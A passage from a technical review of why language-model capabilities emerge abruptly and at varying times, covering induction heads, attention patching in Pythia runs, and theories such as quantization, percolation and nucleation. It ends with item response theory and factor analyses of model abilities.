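where *v*ⱼ is a vector that the head computes from the model's activity at position *j*. The full table of weights for a text is the head's *attention pattern*. A pattern is *sparse* if most of the weight goes to a few tokens. Early in training, the weights are often spread almost evenly.

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it. Suppose a text contains the word "attention", which the model reads as the two tokens "atten" and "tion", and "atten" appears again later. A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the position of "tion" also records that "atten" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "atten" attends mostly to the position with this record and makes the token there, "tion", more likely to be predicted next.

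The same mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw together in training. It therefore contributes to *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without changing the parameters.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a short window of training in which induction heads form and the model's predictions change. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the researchers trained some small models on a different dataset. Afterwards, models were worse at predicting a token that differed from what had followed the same word earlier in the text, as one would expect from a copying mechanism.

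*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measured the change more directly on a small labelling task. The researchers subtracted a head's attention to the wrong label in the prompt from its attention to the right one. This difference rose as the loss suddenly dropped, and accuracy reached 99.99%. When they cut the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output, accuracy fell by only 0.01 points. The first layer's heads had helped to reduce the loss earlier in training, so the model had switched to a different method.

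### Dating a capability with one prompt

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether new attention patterns also explain why runs differ. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In their copying task, the prompt contains a string of numbers, then repeats it without the last number, which the model must supply.

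They defined the point of emergence as the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction is the correct next token. If the final checkpoint's top prediction is wrong, the capability counts as never having emerged.

Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of checkpoints and needs about eight tests instead of 154. This only works if a model that gets the answer right keeps getting it right at every later checkpoint. They report that this held for their tasks, but the search would fail for the country comparisons described earlier, where accuracy rises, falls and rises again.

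All ten runs learned to copy at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned at quite different times. Timing also varied by task. Even small models learned early to complete a repeated word such as "attention", but most runs at around the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) still could not work out from a short story that John gave something to Mary rather than to himself.

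A blog post on the same experiments, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), describes one 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. Probability is a continuous metric, so the scoring rule did not produce the jump. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a steady climb between two of them would also look like a jump, but that gap is less than 1% of the run.

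### Putting later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran it through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one. If *S* is the earlier pattern, *S*′ the later one and *V* the earlier checkpoint's vectors, the head's output changes from *SV* to *S*′*V*. The rest of the earlier checkpoint's computation changes only as a result of this replacement.

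They measured how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token, picked the 16 heads with the largest effect, and replaced the patterns of all 16 together. This brought out most of the ability in a checkpoint that otherwise failed. According to the blog post, two heads were enough to recover most of the gain on copying. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy.

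The earlier checkpoint could evidently use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. As with the hidden progress that fine-tuning revealed, the model had much of what it needed before this was visible in its answers.

But the experiment is a somewhat easier test than it sounds. In the copying task, the answer is already in the prompt, so a pattern that points to it supplies much of the solution. The team also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely. And the two checkpoints are only one interval apart, so the patching shows what the model lacked just before it succeeded, but not what it had to learn earlier to reach that point.

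Models also learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different times. For seven of the 410-million-parameter runs, Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 attention heads for different copying prompts. Two prompts shared about 6 heads on average, compared with 1 or 2 expected by chance. The researchers suspect that a model learns a single way to copy, but learns separately when to use it. The comparison includes only runs that solved every prompt, so three of the ten runs that solved the original prompt must have failed on at least one other. The date when a model solves a single prompt can therefore be misleading for the task as a whole.

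### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks that do. In the *linear-map* task, the model reads 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and must produce 16 new ones. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits, and is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. In symbols,

$$x' = A x \bmod 2$$

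where each row of the matrix *A* has three ones, which mark the relevant input bits. If an output depends on bits 2, 5 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 0. The matrix stays the same throughout a training run, so the model can learn which bits matter for each output.

The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. At each drop, the model learned one row of the matrix. For one row, two heads shifted from attending almost evenly to attending to the correct bits between steps 2,500 and 3,000. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. Each row has three relevant bits, so the rows should be about equally hard, and it makes sense that chance decides their order.

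Adding a bonus to the correct attention weights removed the long flat periods, and the model learned the task almost immediately, so the delay had come from finding the right bits.

The difficulty depended on how many input bits were relevant to each output. With 16 input bits, tasks were hardest when about 8 were relevant and easier when very few or nearly all were. The blog post suggests that the model in effect searches through possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose 8. But the number of choices can't be the whole explanation. There are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits out of 32, yet after 10,000 steps the model still hadn't learned almost any of the 32-bit tasks, apart from those with 1 or all 32 relevant bits.

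This task also makes sudden learning more likely than ordinary language does. A model that finds two of the three relevant bits can still only guess the output, because the third bit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged. In ordinary language, finding part of a pattern will often improve the prediction a little.

A second task tested the effect of context length. In a *cellular automaton*, a fixed table determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours in the row. The model needs to attend to only a small group of neighbouring cells, however long the row is. Longer rows still made the flat period longer, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers helped the model find the correct cells, the flat period lasted only about 100 steps at every length. They kept the number of tokens per step constant,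 so longer rows also meant fewer examples per step, which may account for part of the slowdown.

Both tasks use patterns that depend on position, whereas an induction head has to match tokens by content. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied induction heads in a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so with twice the context, emergence would take about four times as long.

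The search explanation also suggests why larger models tend to learn earlier. If each of *H* heads independently has the same small chance *r* of finding the pattern at each step, the average wait until one succeeds is about 1/(*rH*). Doubling the number of heads halves both the average wait and the spread between runs. Real tasks often need several heads to work together, so this is only a rough guide.

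The artificial tasks partly support it. Adding heads reduced the final loss on both tasks. But adding layers made models worse on the linear map, and models with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it within 10,000 steps, so more parameters don't always make a capability emerge earlier.

### Stable averages across the same kind of runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, report a much calmer picture. They added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia sizes, again from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These are apparently the runs that Baherwani and colleagues later used. Each new seed changed both the initial parameters and the way documents were combined into batches. The differences between runs therefore can't be blamed on the initial parameters alone, although Baherwani and colleagues mostly describe them that way.

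Accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds at each size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. But similar scores concealed different answers. The team measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two runs agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. From about step 10,000 onwards, kappa was roughly 0.5. If answers are spread evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. They disagree on more than a third, even though their total scores are nearly equal.

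The team also divided each run into five phases using statistics of the parameters, such as their average size. The table gives the step at which a run moved to the next phase and how much that step varied across seeds.

| Model size | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
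| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

*(Thousands of steps. The figures for 410 million parameters leave out the two unusual runs.)*

The phases in the parameters came at very regular times in the smaller models but not in the largest. The larger models, however, learned the copying task more reliably. Regular phases are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular ability will appear at the expected time.

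van der Wal and colleagues conclude that core functions of language emerge at a consistent stage, regardless of seed or size. Part of their case is that scores begin to improve at around step 1,000, close to the point where earlier work had found induction heads. They did not look for induction heads in their own runs. The early, fairly dependable emergence of word repetition in Baherwani and colleagues' tests fits this conclusion, but the results for copying and for the story about John and Mary do not.

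### How a stable order can coexist with random dates

Liu and colleagues found that different models learn tasks in much the same order. This seems to conflict with the randomness described above, but they measured something different. Their smallest models have 410 million parameters, the same as Baherwani and colleagues' largest. Their checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart, usually too far to show a difference of 5 billion tokens between two runs. They also judged when a model had learned a task by its accuracy over a set of prompts, often more than 150, rather than by one prompt.

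The number of prompts can make a large difference. Suppose the date on which run *r* learns prompt *k* of task *τ* is

$$t_{\tau r k} = \mu_\tau + u_{\tau r} + e_{\tau r k}$$

where *μ* is the task's average date over all runs, *u* is the luck of one run on that task, and *e* is the luck of one prompt in that run. If *u* and *e* have standard deviations *σ*ᵤ and *σ*ₑ, the average date over *n* prompts varies between runs with a standard deviation of

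$$\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Take *σ*ᵤ as 5 billion tokens and *σ*ₑ as 20 billion. The date then varies by about 21 billion tokens with one prompt, but only about 5 billion with 100 prompts. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance that a run learns two tasks in the "wrong" order is:

| Gap between the tasks' average dates | One prompt per task | 100 prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
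| 10 billion tokens | 37% | 9% |
| 50 billion tokens | 4% | practically 0% |

These numbers are invented, and an 80% accuracy threshold isn't quite the same as an average date. But they show that single prompts can emerge at random times while easy and hard tasks keep a stable order. They also suggest that most disagreements should involve tasks with similar average dates. The rows of the linear map are the extreme case because they are equally difficult and have no stable order.

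Liu and colleagues' results provide some evidence for this explanation. Each of their models came from a single run, so the comparison already includes any luck in that run. If luck were large compared with the gaps between tasks, models of different designs would be unlikely to agree as well as they do, even allowing for the tie among unlearned tasks that inflates the agreement.

However, using more prompts can't remove *u* or help when a run never learns the task. The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found show that such failures happen. These failures would most disrupt the order in which tasks emerge among those that a model is only just large enough to learn.

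A direct test would evaluate repeated training runs of one model on Liu and colleagues' 91 tasks, with many prompts per task, to estimate separately how much variation comes from tasks, runs and prompts. If the explanation is right, two runs of the same model should learn the tasks in at least as similar an order as two different models do, excluding tasks that neither learns. If runs of the same model often reverse the order of tasks whose average emergence times are far apart, the shared order is much weaker than it looks.

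Part of this test requires no new training, because the checkpoints of all ten 410-million-parameter Pythia runs are public. Models that small will fail many of the tasks, so the test also needs larger models. van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters that another group trained on 210 billion tokens with different seeds. That group analysed 21 checkpoints but had not released them.

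## Theories of why tasks are learned at different times

If models learn tasks in a fairly stable order, something about the tasks or the training text must make some tasks slower to learn than others. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. A model may learn a task late because the skill it requires is rare in the text, because the task combines several skills, because it relies on a more general structure that the model has to learn first, or because several parts of a mechanism have to form together.

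### Rare skills

According to Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call *quanta*. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list, and a model either has it or lacks it. They assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that usefulness falls off as a power law. The quantum of rank *k* matters for a share of predictions equal to

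$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where *α* sets how quickly the shares fall, and *ζ*(*α*+1) is the constant that makes them add up to 1.

In the simplest version, every prediction depends on exactly one quantum. It costs *b* if the model lacks that quantum and *a* if the model has it. A model with the first *n* quanta therefore has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

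Approximating the sum with an integral gives a smooth power law, even though the model learns each quantum in a single jump.

To turn ranks into dates, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the number of training steps a quantum needs is inversely proportional to *p*ₖ. If the first takes *T* steps, quantum *k* takes *T* × *k*^(*α*+1). Here is a small example with *α* = 1, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1:

| Training steps | Quanta learned | Loss | Drop due to the newest quantum |
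|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 4*T* | 2 | 0.240 | 0.152 |
| 16*T* | 4 | 0.135 | 0.038 |
| 64*T* | 8 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| 256*T* | 16 | 0.037 | 0.002 |

Each fourfold increase in training cuts the loss by roughly half. When the model learns the sixteenth quantum, it goes from always failing to always succeeding at one skill, but the average loss drops by only 0.002, which would be hard to see on a plot.

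Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset that mixed 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, a network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the team had built in both the power law and the division into separate puzzles.

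The evidence from language is much weaker. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of about 1.08. The team estimated the actual frequencies by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how they would change the smallest Pythia model's parameters. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which the team considered uncertain by 0.2 or more. The team also used only tokens that this model already predicted well, so the groups provide little evidence about skills that only larger models learn.

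The loss on most individual tokens also fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. This fits the theory if a typical token depends on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that loss usually falls faster with training steps than the theory predicts.

Frequency can't be the only influence on timing either. In the linear-map task, every output bit appeared equally often, but the time models took to learn each one depended on how many input bits affected it. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers a variant that accounts for this by placing a barrier of a different height between the model and each skill. If the heights follow an exponential distribution, the learning times follow a power law, and this doesn't require the frequencies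 to follow one.

### Combinations of skills

A common skill can still belong to a task that the model learns late, if the task needs other skills too. Suppose a task needs *k* skills, the model applies each one correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. Then

$$P(\text{success}) \approx p^k$$

This is the exact-match formula with skills in place of tokens, and it likewise predicts that tasks combining more skills will pass a given threshold later. A model that applies each skill correctly 70% of the time passes a 50% threshold on single skills, but scores 49% on pairs and 24% on groups of four. It passes on groups of four once *p*, its accuracy on each skill, reaches about 84%.

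The formula predicts that models learn combinations of skills later than the component skills, and that the lag grows with *k*. But it doesn't explain when the components themselves are learned, and it assumes that errors on different skills are independent, which they rarely are. With two skills at 80% each, the formula gives 64%, but the true score could be anywhere from 60%, if the two skills never fail on the same question, to 80%, if they always fail together. A model may also have both skills but be unable to chain them, in which case the formula overestimates its score. The task order that Liu and colleagues measured is consistent with this lag, although differences in answer format make the comparison unreliable.

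Arora and Goyal (2023) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, they argue from the falling loss alone that competence on combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence on single skills.

Their theory treats language as a large collection of short texts, each of which needs *k* skills drawn at random from a long list. To test understanding, they imagine adding multiple-choice questions to the texts. For example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" might be followed by the question "Who feared violence?" Answering it requires understanding pronouns, cause and effect, and what councilmen and demonstrators are like. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its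 success rate on questions about texts that need both.

They then assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the *excess* loss, which is the part of the loss that a perfect model would not have. They use a published scaling law for models with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of text itself, so only the other two terms count as excess. They shrink by about half when parameters and tokens both increase tenfold.

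Each text draws its skills at random, so a small set of texts on which the model makes mistakes can't contain most of the uses of many different skills. Without this randomness, a low average error wouldn't guarantee competence on most skills, because the errors might all fall on the same ones. If each text needs 8 skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, Arora and Goyal's formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate below about 31%. With 16 skills per text, the limit falls to about 24%.

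The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining the texts in pairs and counting a pair as failed if the model makes a mistake on either text. Pairs then fail at most twice as often as single texts, so halving the loss offsets this. In general, if the loss falls by a factor of *k*, the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for groups of *k* skills. Under the scaling law above, the guarantee holds for pairs after a tenfold increase in scale, groups of four after a hundredfold increase, and groups of eight after a thousandfold increase.

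This agrees with *p*^*k* better than the two arguments' reputations suggest. If the model gets each skill wrong a small share *ε* of the time, then

$$p^k = (1-\varepsilon)^k \approx 1 - k\varepsilon$$

and the error on each skill must fall by a factor of *k* before the combination is as reliable as a single skill used to be. Arora and Goyal require the loss to fall by the same factor. A thousandfold lag for groups of eight is "almost as fast" only on a logarithmic scale.

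Their result is stronger in one way, since it doesn't assume that errors are independent and it covers combinations the model has never seen. A set of 10,000 skills contains more than 10²⁷ groups of eight, far more than any training text could include. In their illustration, a model that handles single skills after training on 10 billion tokens would handle most groups of eight after 10 trillion.

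However, the theory measures competence on one skill using texts that need several others as well. A text that needs five skills counts towards five single skills and ten pairs, and a mistake on it counts against all of them. Liu and colleagues instead test each component by itself, such as turning "run" into "running". The theory therefore doesn't predict how much later the same model will manage "RUNNING", which also requires capitalization. The theory also applies only to text like the training text, and it guarantees only a minimum level of competence, so a real model may acquire combinations sooner.

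### General structure before narrow tasks

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a different reason for delays, based on the order in which a transformer learned an artificial language. The language's grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and its *type constraints* determine which words can go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The transformer spent 80% of its training on writing sentences freely, 10% on unscrambling shuffled sentences, and 10% on writing sentences that included given words.

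The model wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its accuracy on these combinations jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect. Soon afterwards, it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words, mainly where knowing grammar and these combinations was enough.

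The transformer took much longer to learn descriptions. The language has ten classes of things, each with its own set of possible properties, so a model that ignores the classes gets about 10% of descriptions right. The transformer's accuracy stayed slightly above that level until roughly 10,000 steps, then rose slowly to 30–35%. The team estimates that remembering pairs from the training text could have given it at most 20% when the rise began. They conclude that it had begun to infer which properties fit a thing without having seen the two together.

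One explanation for why some tasks are learned later is *percolation*, the sudden appearance of one large cluster in a network as random links accumulate. In this network, each entity, such as "lawyer", and each property, such as "walks", is a dot, and a link joins an entity to a property if they appear together in the text. If "man" and "lawyer" are both linked to "tall", and "man" is also linked to "walks", a model could infer that lawyers walk. Early on, the dots form many small clusters, and the model can't make such inferences between separate clusters. Once most of the dots belong to one cluster, the model can infer most of the missing links.

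A short calculation gives the threshold. With |*E*| entities, |*K*| properties and a probability *p* for each possible link, an entity leads to about *p*|*K*| properties, and each of those leads to about *p*|*E*| other entities. The cluster keeps growing if an entity leads on average to more than one other entity, which means that *p*²|*E*||*K*| is greater than 1. The threshold is therefore

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}}$$

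A class in the main experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. The threshold is about 0.25%, or roughly 400 of the 162,000 possible links.

If links accumulate at a steady rate, the time taken to learn should grow with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this pattern for descriptions. The model learned grammar and the combinations of subjects, verbs and objects at the same time regardless of the number of properties, as expected if they don't depend on descriptive properties.

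The formula did worse on the narrower task. For unscrambling sentences with descriptions, the time to emergence grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would make it eight times as long. When the team doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The team has no explanation for either exponent. The formula predicts only how the time to emergence changes with the size of the problem. If remembered pairs could account for 15% accuracy when accuracy began to climb, the text had probably linked far more than 0.25% of the pairs by then.

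*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies similar reasoning to skills and proposes that a model can do a task only if a path connects every pair of skills the task needs. If the large cluster of connected skills contains a share *γ* of all skills, the chance that it contains *m* randomly chosen skills is about *γ*^*m*, so models should learn tasks that need more skills later. The score on a benchmark that mixes tasks with different values of *m* averages their curves, so it rises more gradually.

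Lubana and colleagues also propose reserving the word "emergence" for cases where several tasks improve together because the model has learned a structure they share. They knew the structures in their artificial language in advance. To test the idea on an ordinary language model, researchers would have to guess the structure, find a way to measure it, and check that the model learns it before improving at the tasks that supposedly depend on it.

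### Parts that must align together

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) argues that many capabilities begin in a way similar to *nucleation* in freezing water. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until enough molecules happen to line up and start a crystal. Similarly, a mechanism such as an induction head needs several parts, and the last ones bring no benefit until they are all in place, so they have to form together by chance. The paper is an unreplicated preprint from July 2026 by a single independent researcher.

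The rate at which a mechanism forms is

$$J = N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K} - D$$

*N* is the number of places in the network where the mechanism could form, *ν* is the frequency of attempts, *K* is the number of missing parts, and *D* is the rate at which training breaks up unfinished mechanisms. The factor *σ*(*c*) depends on the concentration *c* of relevant examples in the training data, and is zero when *c* is below a minimum. If each missing part has a probability *e*^(−*β*) of being in place on a given attempt, all *K* are in place with probability *e*^(−*βK*). The *p*^*k* argument has the same form, but its product is the chance of using skills correctly rather than the chance of acquiring one.

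The formula leads to a way of forecasting emergence. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and this *precursor* appears first. If the two mechanisms have equally many places to form and equally frequent attempts, the ratio of their average dates is

$$\frac{t_{\text{mechanism}}}{t_{\text{precursor}}} = e^{\beta(K-1)}$$

For induction, *K* is 2. Dong estimated the ratio as 1.241 from five Pythia models and fixed it before looking at six others. If the precursor's attention score passes 0.5 at step 800, for example, the induction head's score should do so at about step 993. All six predictions were within the 25% margin that Dong had set in advance, and the median error was 5%. OLMo 1B, which has a different design and was trained on different text, had a ratio of 1.244.

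Fixing the ratio in advance was good practice, but a 25% margin is very generous for a ratio this close to 1. A prediction that the induction head would appear at the same time as its precursor would also pass, because with a true ratio of 1.241 it would be only 19% too early. The median error of 5% is better evidence, but it depends on interpolating between checkpoints, and other reasonable choices of threshold and interpolation gave median errors of up to 13%. The forecasts also cover only induction, and five of the six new models were versions of Pythia trained on text with the duplicates removed, so they were closely related to the models used to estimate the ratio.

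The accuracy of the forecasts is also a slight problem for the theory. If a mechanism forms only after a rare coincidence, the waiting time should follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Individual dates would then vary too much for a formula for averages to predict them to within 5%. Dong argues that the stages of a run speed up and slow down together, so this variation cancels out in the ratio. That is plausible, but it would mean that much of the forecasts' success comes from the shared pace, and a theory without nucleation could also predict a stable ratio.

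More direct evidence comes from small transformers that learned to compute whether a group of bits had an odd or even sum. Dong trained some of the required parts beforehand and timed how long the networks took to learn the rest. With three parts left to learn, mechanisms of three, four and five parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps, respectively. This fits the claim that learning time depends only on the missing parts, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. On an earlier task that used sums, the networks found a shortcut that needed only two parts however many numbers they had to add, so Dong withdrew those results as measurements of how long each part takes to learn.

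Dong removed one necessary part at a time from the mechanisms for seven capabilities in Pythia models. A median of 17% of the capability remained, whereas removing an unrelated attention head left it intact. This shows that the finished mechanism needs its parts, but the parts could still have formed one at a time during training.

Baherwani and colleagues' finding that runs with different seeds learned to copy at quite different times is compatible with Dong's forecasts, although Dong presents them as a "direct counterexample" to random timing. Dong's main forecast starts only when the precursor has appeared, and a second version, with a median error of 12.8%, relies on a single attention score at step 512, so both use information from the run being forecast. The seed could still make the precursor appear early or late, and the timing of the induction head would shift with it. Each of the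 six new models was also a single run. Researchers could test this properly with the repeated Pythia runs by checking whether the ratio stays near 1.24 across all ten seeds at each size.

### When a skill becomes more common in the data

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict if developers add more examples of a skill to the training text.

| Theory | Effect of making a skill twice as common |
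|---|---|
| Quantization | The model learns it in about half as many steps |
| *p*^*k* | Combinations benefit most if the skill was their weakest part |
| Arora and Goyal | The skill and its combinations become reliable sooner, by an unspecified amount |
| Percolation | New pairings bring the date forward, but repeats of old ones don't |
| Nucleation | Below a minimum concentration, nothing happens; above it, the wait gets shorter |

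The *p*^*k* argument can be used to calculate how an improvement in *p* affects a combination of skills, but another theory is needed to predict the size of that improvement. If a task needs one skill that the model applies correctly 95% of the time and another that it applies correctly 40% of the time, it succeeds about 38% of the time. Raising the stronger skill to 99% adds less than two points, while raising the weaker one to 60% adds 19. Under Arora and Goyal's theory, too, extra practice with one skill helps with combinations that do not appear in the new examples.

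An experiment could test percolation by keeping the number of added sentences fixed and varying how many different pairings they contain. If percolation explains emergence, a thousand sentences about a thousand pairings should make the capability emerge much earlier than a thousand sentences about only ten pairings. Under the quantization model, the two sets would have the same effect if they use the skill equally often.

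Dong's experiments provide some evidence for a minimum concentration. Dong trained a Pythia model with 70 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which were meant to encourage an induction head to form. None formed in 12 runs where these passages made up 26% of the data or less, but one formed in four out of five runs at 28%. Larger batches didn't help below the minimum. The head took about 1,400 steps to form at 30% and about 470 at 50%. If this time were inversely proportional to frequency, as in the quantization model, it would have fallen only to about 840 steps.

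These percentages can't be general requirements, since the original Pythia models formed induction heads on ordinary text without added passages. Dong claims only that the overall pattern generalizes. Some settings had only two or three runs.

Timing may matter as well as quantity. When Dong switched to the mixed data immediately, the induction head took about 506 steps to form. When the switch came after 600 steps of ordinary text, it took 1,108, and when it came after 3,600, the head didn't form in the next 4,400 steps. Dong attributes this to attention heads becoming specialized for other functions. Resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend made learning possible again in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what they pass on helped in none. The quantization model has no point after which a skill can't be learned, because extra examples should always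 make the skill appear sooner.

These predictions are hard to tell apart with existing data, as the country comparisons by Chan and colleagues show. When correct comparisons made up 0.1% of the text, their small models began to use the true values at about step 2,500. With ten times as many correct comparisons, the quantization model would predict about step 250, which fits the change observed within the first 1,000 steps. With a tenth as many, it would predict about step 25,000, but the models never used the true values. Either the correct comparisons' share of the text was below a necessary minimum or training was too short, and a much longer run would help distinguish these explanations.

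## One general ability or many separate ones

A single ability that improves steadily would make a model succeed at tasks one after another, as long as some tasks are harder than others. This pattern therefore does not by itself show that the model is acquiring separate abilities.

Psychologists describe this with *item response theory*, which they developed for human tests. In its one-factor form, each test-taker has one ability *t* and each task *i* has one difficulty *b*ᵢ. The chance of success is

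$$P_i = s\big(a(t-b_i)\big), \qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *s* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *a* sets how steeply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose *a* is 2, and three tasks have difficulties of 1, 2 and 4:

| Model's ability | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 0.2% |
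| 2 | 88% | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% | 50% |

With a threshold of 50%, the tasks emerge at three different points. The model with an ability of 4 only has more of the same ability as the model with an ability of 2, but someone who tested just these two would see task C go from 2% to 50% and might conclude that the stronger model had gained a new ability. A single ability would also produce a shared order of tasks, like the one Liu and colleagues found during pretraining, but so could separate skills of different difficulty.

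### What one ability cannot produce

Suppose model X solves task A but not task B, while model Y solves B but not A. This *crossed pattern* couldn't occur if success depended on a single ability and each task had a fixed difficulty, because any model that solved the harder task would also solve the easier one. The pattern is therefore evidence of at least two abilities.

The example above gives every task the same slope, but real tasks have different slopes. As a result, a weak model can score higher on task A than on task B while a strong model does the reverse, which looks like a crossed pattern but isn't one. For example, if A has a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and B has a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 0 scores 50% on A and 5% on B, while a model with an ability of 2 scores 73% on A and 95% on B. The strong model still beats the weak one on both tasks.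 If there is only one ability, model X can't beat model Y on one task and lose to it on another, whatever the slopes. Comparing models on each task is therefore a safer test for separate abilities than comparing each model's scores across tasks.

The differences also have to be larger than noise. A score of *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At a score of 75%, the standard error is about 3 points for one model's score and 4.4 points for the difference between two models' scores. A lead of up to about 9 points could therefore be luck.

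Whether one factor can summarize performance depends on who takes the tests. People without scientific training tend to do well on visual puzzles and badly on GPQA, and many models do the reverse. One factor might therefore be enough to compare models with one another but not with people.

### What factor studies have found

Checking pairs of models one at a time wastes most of the data. *Factor analysis* starts from the correlations between tests across many models, and looks for a small number of underlying quantities that would account for them. A related method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, this first component captures a share of the variance equal to

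$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The first component explains 20% of the variance across five unrelated tests and 77% across five tests that correlate at 0.71. A large first component therefore shows little more than that the tests correlate strongly.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the first factor study of language models was *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). Ilić and Gignac followed in 2024 with a much larger sample. More recent studies include *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

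| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with about 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component with 90% |

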